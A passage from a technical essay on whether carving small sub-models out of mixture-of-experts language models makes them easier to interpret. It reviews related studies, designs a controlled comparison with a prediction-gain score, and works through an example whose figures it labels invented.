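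A whole expert may be the wrong unit to cut out when isolating a skill. Herbst and colleagues had a language model label several hundred experts. Using most of these labels, another model could distinguish the expert's examples from others with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) above 0.8. One expert closes brackets in LaTeX. But they based the labels on the text where each expert had its largest effect, and Zimmermann and colleagues found that extreme examples make a vision unit look clearer than it ordinarily is.

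Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, selected the 6.25% of neurons in every layer that contributed most on each kind of text, such as medicine, mathematics or code. Two samples of the same kind shared 58–74% of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15–24%. Of the neurons selected for only one kind, 66–83% were in experts where that kind was over-represented, but those experts also served other kinds. Keeping or removing whole experts would therefore lose some of a subject's neurons and keep many that belong to other subjects. Zhou and colleagues instead pruned individual neurons, and models that kept 75% of them retained 91–98% of their performance on average. Those models still covered all the subjects, so a single subject might need far fewer neurons, but the team didn't carve out models for single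 subjects.

Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, argue that individual experts still have mixed meanings, but that the sequence of experts a token passes through has a clear one. A colon takes different paths through Qwen3-30B-A3B depending on whether it introduces a list, separates hours from minutes or declares a type in Python. In another model, "overseas" and two Chinese words for it followed the same path through nine layers. Each of those layers has 32 experts, so counting one leading expert per layer gives $32^9$ possible paths, or about 35 trillion. A path chosen by the router is therefore a short explanation only for a reader who already knows what the path means.

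Two further designs make the active part mathematically simpler. In *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, Schug (2026) shrinks each expert to a single neuron with no nonlinearity. Once the gating network has made its choice, what the layer does to a token is a sum of a few rank-one matrices:

$$W(z) = \sum_{i:\, g_i \neq 0} g_i\, w_i^{\text{out}} (w_i^{\text{in}})^{\top}.$$

In the largest models, each token used less than 0.1% of the feed-forward parameters, and the models predicted text competitively with other designs that used the same training compute. In a small model trained on children's stories, Schug found that the layer treated "dog" much as it treated other animals, and one character's name much as it treated another's. For "wore", even the closest matches were distant and had no evident connection. In this case study, Schug didn't compare how well readers understood the design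 with how well they understood a dense model. The selected neurons are linear, so everything nonlinear in the layer happens in the selection, and a reader who takes the selection as given has skipped the nonlinear part.

*Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2025) approximates a trained dense layer with tens of thousands of linear sublayers, of which a few are active at a time. In four models of up to 3 billion parameters, these sublayers reproduced the original layers more accurately than transcoders with the same number of parameters did. On tests of how well single units detect or steer concepts, they were competitive with transcoders but not clearly better. Each sublayer transforms the whole set of hidden neurons, which remains dense, so one active sublayer may need more explanation than one active transcoder feature.

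All these figures concern one token at a time, whereas rrenaud wants one small model per query. Suppose a router picks 8 of 128 experts for each token, evenly and independently. After $n$ tokens, the share of experts that have been active at least once is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{8}{128}\right)^n,$$

which is 72% after 20 tokens and over 99% after 100. Real routers favour some experts on a given subject, so the true share would be lower, but a model that uses a sixteenth of its experts per token may still need most of them for one paragraph.

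### A matched comparison

A carved-out model always has fewer parameters than the original, so being smaller doesn't show that it is easier to interpret. To show that, researchers have to compare how well people understand each model. Even the sixteen-fold gap that Gao and colleagues found between sparse and dense models is a difference in circuit size, which doesn't measure how well people understand the circuits.

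In a fair test, researchers would list the behaviours to study before knowing which ones can be carved out cleanly. For each behaviour, they would set aside some queries and use the rest to carve out the part and study both models. They would also set a level of performance that both models must reach on the queries set aside. If the part answers 85% of those correctly and the full model 95%, the part might have a simpler explanation only because it can't do everything the full model can.

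The groups studying the two models need the same tools and the same amount of time. If one group gets a transcoder trained on its model, the other should get one trained on its own. Assigning researchers at random would keep the better ones from ending up in one group. Nobody should explain the same behaviour in both models, since what they learned from the first would help with the second.

Afterwards, new readers predict the model's answers to the held-out queries and to altered versions of them, such as the same medical question about an older patient. If readers with the explanation are right a fraction $P$ of the time, and readers who have seen only examples of the model's answers a fraction $P_0$, the gain from the explanation is

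$$G = \frac{P - P_0}{1 - P_0}.$$

This has the same form as Mankash and colleagues' score. Each model needs its own $P_0$, because a narrow model's answers might be easier to predict even for people who know nothing about its internals. Researchers who want to explain the original should also test how well readers can predict the *original's* answers from an explanation of the part.

The most important control is the same behaviour studied inside the full model. People who want to explain one answer from a large model look for a circuit and ignore the rest. The carved-out model therefore has to be easier to explain than that circuit, which is a much harder test than being easier to explain than the full model.

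Comparing the carved-out model with a random sub-network of the same size shows whether the choice of parts matters. The random sub-network should have the same number of components in each layer and get the same retraining. Zhou and colleagues used a similar baseline to test whether samples of the same subject share neurons only because they use the same experts. They kept the number of neurons from each expert fixed and calculated how much random choices within experts would overlap. With 6.25% of neurons selected, the real overlap was 22 to 40 percentage points higher on average. If retrained random parts are as capable and readable as the selected ones, the benefit comes from the model's small size rather than from the choice of parts. Michaud and colleagues' results in Llama suggest that random parts might match selected ones in capability.

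Researchers should also train a model of the same size from scratch on the narrow task. If it performs as well as the carved one and people understand it equally well, someone who only needs a small model that works has no reason to carve. On tasks like 16-bit parity, this control would probably never reach the required performance, which would itself be an argument for carving.

### What the part leaves out

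A small part can look simple because something outside it does the difficult work. One place for that work is the set of average activations that replace the removed components. The averages of all the components removed up to layer $\ell$ add up to one constant vector in the residual stream,

$$b_\ell = \sum_{k \in \text{removed},\; k \le \ell} \bar{c}_k,$$

where $\bar{c}_k$ is the average output of component $k$. In GPT-2 Small, this is only 768 numbers per layer, so it adds almost nothing to the size of the part. It can still contribute a great deal to the answer, as when averages over similar sentences set the model up to output a name. Researchers can check this by taking the averages over ordinary text and seeing how much performance falls. Whatever the part loses is something the explanation has to account for.

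Some parts also receive live inputs from the rest of the model, such as the attention patterns in an attribution graph. An explanation that takes these inputs as given doesn't explain how the model produced them. A true carved-out model avoids this problem because it has no live inputs.

The selector that picks a part for each query is the easiest component to overlook. A system for yes-or-no questions could have two parts, one that always answers "yes" and one that always answers "no". Each part can be fully explained in one line, and the system answers every question correctly if the selector always picks the right part. All the reasoning is then in the selector, which nobody has explained. A real selector would do less of the reasoning, but any selector that reads the query can pass information about the answer through its choice of part.

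Researchers could test this by taking two questions on the same topic with different answers and giving each question the part that the selector chose for the other. If the parts compute the answers, each answer should still fit its own question. In the system with two constant parts, the answers would swap. Researchers also have to include the selector when they measure performance. If every part answers 90% of its own questions correctly, but the selector picks the wrong part for 5% of questions and those all fail, the system gets only 85.5% right.

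### An example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. A hospital wants to know how a model with a billion parameters answers questions about drug interactions. One team carves out a model with 50 million parameters, and another studies the same behaviour inside the full model. Both models answer 90% of new questions correctly. Readers of either team's explanation can predict 85% of the described model's answers, compared with 70% for readers who saw only examples, so the gain $G$ is 0.5 for both. The teams needed different numbers of hours to reach this gain.

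| Invented figures | Carved-out model | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 50 million | 1 billion |
| Components in the explanation | 120 | 300 |
| Finding the part or circuit | 10 h | 6 h |
| Reading the components, at 10 minutes each | 20 h | 50 h |
| Explaining the fixed averages | 6 h | 6 h |
| Explaining the selector | 24 h | none |
| Checking the findings in the full model | 12 h | none |
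| Total | 72 h | 62 h |

The part has a twentieth of the original model's parameters, and its explanation has fewer than half as many components, but explaining it takes ten hours longer. Reading the part is much quicker, but the selector, which the team explaining the original doesn't need, takes up most of the time saved. Checking that the findings hold in the original takes more than the rest.

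More topics would change the result, because the team has to explain the selector only once. For $n$ topics, the carved-out models take $24 + 48n$ hours and the full model takes $62n$. With two topics, the carved-out models take 120 hours and the full model takes 124. But work on the full model can also be reused. If half of its components appear again in the second topic, the team saves 25 hours of reading, and the total falls to 99. Carved-out models that share a base also allow some reuse, but reusing half of their 120 components saves only 10 hours, for a total of 110.

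If the hospital stops using the full model and gives its doctors the carved-out model's answers instead, nobody has to check the findings in the full model. The carved-out model then takes 60 hours for a single topic, compared with 62 for the full model.
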